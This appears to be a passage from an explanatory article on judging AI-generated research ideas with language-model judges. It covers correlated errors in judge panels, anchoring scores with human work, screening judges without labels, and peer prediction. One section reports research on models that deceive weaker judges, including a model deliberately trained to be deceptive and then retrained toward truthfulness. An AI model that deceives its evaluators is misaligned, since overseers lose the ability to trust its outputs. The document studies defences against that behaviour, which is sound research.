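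By the same formula, 100 labels combined with the invented judge's ratings would be worth about 200 labels for generator A but only 124 for B. The judge is less useful for B because B's flaws are harder to spot, which is also why B needs fresh labels more.

The limit can sometimes be avoided. The constrained likelihood method allows some bias, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Judging can also be easier than generating. An evaluator with enough data can instead train a specialised judge, as Bao and colleagues did with scientists' ratings, but this takes thousands of labels, and a reward model can become outdated when generators improve.

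### Panels and shared errors

Averaging several judges cancels errors only if the judges make different ones. A judge's score for an idea can be written as

score = quality + error shared by all judges + the judge's own error

Averaging over many judges shrinks the last term and leaves the shared error unchanged.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), Kohli measured how much of the error is shared. Nine leading models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The reference labels came from 100 human annotations per item. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. For k judges whose errors correlate at r, the number of independent judges that would be equally informative is

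k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With nine judges and r = 0.39, the effective number of independent judges is 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation would never raise it above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would produce fewer than one such item. About half of these shared mistakes were false claims of a contradiction.

Asking the same judge repeatedly adds little information. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), models predicted the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a product to different users. Sixteen votes from one model carried only as much information as 1.9 to 2.6 independent votes. Replacing half of them with votes from another model made no clear difference.

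Yang and colleagues likewise found that judges from different model families still made correlated errors when they shared a prompt. When the researchers assumed independent errors, their predictions of same-model panels' accuracy were off by about 8 to 9 percentage points. Accounting for the correlation reduced the typical prediction error to below 1 point.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared panels with single judges on seven sets of items and found that no panel using the median score was reliably more accurate than the best single judge. The comparison somewhat favours the single judge, because it was chosen after the accuracy results were known. On 83 items that a cheaper model called Jev had confidently got wrong, the median of three language models matched Jev's wrong answer 82 times.

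A strength gap causes a further problem, which remains even when judges vote independently. Suppose five independent judges, each with the invented error rates used earlier, decide by majority vote. For generator A, FA falls from 20% to 6%. For generator B, each judge accepts half of the flawed ideas, so the majority also accepts half. TA rises from 90% to 99% for both. The panel then accepts 62% of A's ideas and 75% of B's, and B's undeserved lead grows from 8 points to 13. If each judge accepted 60% of B's flawed ideas, the majority would accept 68% of them.

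Panels are more useful against differences in leniency. In CyclicJudge, Zhu and colleagues rotate the judges, so that the first judge scores one answer, the second scores the next, and so on. Each judge scores every generator equally often, and the total number of calls is the same as with a single judge. With five calls per question on MT-Bench, a randomly chosen single judge disagreed with the full panel about the best model 51% of the time, compared with 20% for the rotation. But this test uses the panel's average as the reference, and the researchers point out that this average includes any bias that all the judges share. The rotation therefore only reproduces the panel's average ratings with fewer calls.

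### Human work as a fixed reference

An evaluator can also give the judge work of known quality. Mo and colleagues rewrote landmark papers as short hypotheses in the same format as the models' ideas. Depending on the discipline, the judges scored these hypotheses 1.00 to 2.24 points out of 10 above the average for models that had searched the literature themselves. A set of award-winning papers averaged 7.71, higher than any model's average.

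The award papers act as anchors that show where known work falls on the scale. If their score drops from 7.7 to 6.9 when an evaluator replaces the judge, the change must come from the judge. Anchors also help readers interpret a generator's score of 7.2, because they can compare it with the 7.7 that the same judge gives excellent human work.

Some of these papers may have been in the judges' training data, though. The system retrieves only earlier literature for comparison and instructs the judges to rely on it instead of what they learned in training, but their scores may still reflect that an idea became famous. The researchers also developed their scoring method over seven rounds of calibration. If they used the landmark papers to guide those rounds, the papers' high scores are partly a result of the tuning.

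Evaluators also need anchors at the bottom of the scale. GPT-5.4 rejected nearly all of the sound proposals that Ho and colleagues had spoiled with unsuitable experiments, but it approved more than a third of the proposals that reviewers had found flawed. Easy anchors like the spoiled proposals can therefore make a judge look far more reliable than it is. Testing a judge across a strength gap requires anchors with flaws as subtle as those in the strongest generator's work, and experts have to find or plant those flaws.

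### Screening judges before experts are available

Some judges are bad enough to reject without any labels. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) propose a six-stage procedure for this in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* and try it on a model that coaches dental hygiene students.

1. The evaluator decides what to measure and leaves anything that code can check to code.
2. The evaluator looks for missing, duplicated, constant or out-of-range scores.
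3. Candidate judges score the same items as two commercial models. A candidate passes on a criterion if its agreement with them isn't clearly different from their agreement with each other.
4. The evaluator tests whether judges favour their own model family or the source of the training data.
5. The evaluator checks whether the choice between generators depends on the judge.
6. Experts grade the work independently, and the evaluator compares the judges with them.

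Two of the three candidate judges passed the third stage on six of seven criteria. The procedure also exposed problems that the average scores had hidden. Some answers from one generator had been cut off, and one commercial judge reported invented facts that no other judge found. Granite, one of the two generators, led in 29 of 35 combinations of judge and criterion, but under the procedure this was not a clear win on any criterion.

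The researchers didn't carry out the sixth stage, and they state that agreement between judges can't show that any of them is accurate. In the third stage, a candidate passes if the confidence interval for the difference includes zero. Small samples give wide intervals, so a candidate is more likely to pass when the evaluator collects less data. A better rule would require the whole interval to lie within an acceptable range.

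Screening judges by their agreement with one another doesn't correct for a strength gap, because if they all miss the same subtle flaws in a strong generator's work, they will agree and pass. In the study of A/B tests, independently configured judges agreed with each other more than with the real results. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* therefore recommends comparing these two kinds of agreement before treating consensus as evidence.

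### Peer prediction

Peer prediction measures how well one answer helps to predict another, whereas the methods so far rely on a model to judge whether an answer is good. A weak model may be able to make this measurement without knowing which answer is right. Qiu and colleagues adapted the method from economics as an alternative to judges that larger models can deceive.

Several models, the participants, answer the same question. Another model, the expert, estimates the probability that a second participant gave its answer, first without and then with the first participant's answer in the prompt. The first participant scores

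log Pr(other answer, given this one) − log Pr(other answer)

The method repeats this for every pair of participants and every expert, then adds up the scores. Each expert also gets a score, which is highest when its probabilities match its real expectations.

Suppose the question is whether the crop-disease program would still work under a different lamp. "Yes" and "no" are equally likely in advance, and two participants' private beliefs match 80% of the time. Participant 1 believes the answer is "no".

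If participant 1 answers honestly, the expert raises the probability that participant 2 answers "no" from 0.5 to 0.8. With natural logarithms, participant 1 scores log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 if participant 2 answers "no", and log(0.2/0.5) = −0.92 otherwise. Since participant 2 answers "no" 80% of the time, the average score is 0.8 × 0.47 − 0.2 × 0.92 = 0.19. If participant 1 lies and answers "yes", the expert expects another "yes" and is usually wrong, so the average falls to −0.64. An answer that doesn't change the expert's prediction scores 0. Honesty therefore earns the highest average score of the three, even though nobody has checked whether the program works.

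### What the honesty theorem guarantees

The first theorem, a known result in economics, assumes that all participants and experts try to maximise their scores and share the same beliefs about how likely each combination of private answers is. Under these assumptions, honest answers and honest probabilities form an equilibrium, meaning nobody can expect to gain by lying while the others are honest. No other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected score. The evaluator doesn't need to know the shared beliefs.

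The theorem doesn't rule out lies that score as well as honest answers. In the example, if all participants swapped "yes" and "no", their answers would predict each other just as well. An answer also counts as honest if the participant believes it, even if it is false. If most models share a false belief, reporting it earns a high score, so peer prediction doesn't remove the shared errors that weaken panels.

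Qiu and colleagues prove a second theorem for agents with different beliefs. The agents' beliefs must come independently from the same population, and there must be limits on how strongly one answer can affect the probability of another (I₀) and how far agents' beliefs can differ (L₀). Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of participants and the number of experts are each at least

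16(I₀ + L₀)/ε × log((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ)

Here ε is the most that anyone could expect to gain by deviating, and |A| is the number of possible answers.

With I₀ + L₀ = 2, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, this condition requires about 280 participants and as many experts for a question with four options, and more than 300,000 of each if answers can be any text of up to 1,000 characters. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, and the researchers got good results with far fewer models. Those results, rather than the theorem, are the main reason to expect the method to work on free text.

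### Why a wider gap helped

In the experiments, peer prediction became better at separating honest from deceptive answers as the participants became larger relative to the expert. It still worked when they were more than 100 times the expert's size, a far larger gap than the one at which ordinary judges failed. Adding participants or experts also made the method more resistant to deception.

The researchers also used the scores to train a model with 8 billion parameters, which earlier training had made deceptive, to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. This recovered most of the lost truthfulness, even when the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on the scores of an ordinary judge with 7 billion parameters worked less well.

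The effect of the gap is probably reversed because each answer can improve a weak expert's predictions more. If an expert already gives another participant's answer a probability of 0.9, a perfect hint can add only log(1/0.9) = 0.11 to the score. If the initial probability is 0.25, a perfect hint can add 1.39, so the scores of honest and deceptive answers can differ more. The expert's task is also easier than a judge's, because it only has to detect that two answers fit together.

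There must be a limit to this, because an expert too weak to connect two answers would give every participant a score of zero. The experiments also used questions with known answers, so the result may not hold for research proposals.

### Could it reward an idea that no peer shares?

Peer prediction rewards answers that make other answers easier to predict, and a new idea may not do that. Suppose five models propose ways to improve the crop-disease program. Four suggest collecting more photographs, and one suggests testing different lamps. The expert initially gives the photograph proposal a probability of 0.5. If reading the lamp proposal lowers this to 0.4, the lamp proposal scores log(0.4/0.5) = −0.22 against each of the others. If reading another request for photographs raises it to 0.7, that request scores +0.34. The common idea gets the higher score even if the lamp test is both newer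 and better.

Qiu and colleagues give a reason for more optimism. A well-informed participant can often predict what less informed ones will say, just as someone who solves a tricky problem can guess where others will go wrong. If the lamp proposal explains that most people will ask for more photographs because they overlook the lighting, it could make the other answers easier to predict. But the score would then reward that explanation rather than the new idea, so training on it could teach a generator to describe what its peers will say.

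The method seems better suited to narrow questions about a proposal than to choosing between proposals. Several models could independently work out whether the leaf photographs need a control for lighting, or whether an earlier paper contains the same test, while a new idea might occur to only one of them. Even on narrow questions, all the models could overlook the same obscure paper.

### What a study should report

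No remedy here removes the need for expert labels of the strongest generator's work. Fiedler gives a checklist for reporting corrected scores, and most of it applies to ratings of research. Combined with the other evidence, it suggests that a study should report:

- The exact versions of the generator and judge, and how the study measured the strength of each.
- The prompt, the scale and the scoring format, including how many attempts each generator had and whether a template removed differences in length.
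- TA and FA for each generator separately, with confidence intervals, the number of labels behind them and who provided the labels.
- Whether the scores are raw or corrected, by which method, and what sources of uncertainty the intervals cover.
- Agreement with experts, corrected for chance, next to the agreement between experts. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and concluded that the usual percentage agreement overstates how well judges tell good answers from bad ones.
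- For a panel, the correlation between the judges' errors and the number of independent votes it is worth.
- The scores of fixed anchors at both ends of the scale, so that readers can compare the study with later ones that use another judge.

Fiedler advises weakening the claim, rather than choosing the correction with the most attractive result, if TA and FA are close together or clearly differ between generators that the study treats alike. A study without labels for its strongest generator can report that a particular judge preferred that generator's ideas, but it has no basis for claiming that more of them are sound.
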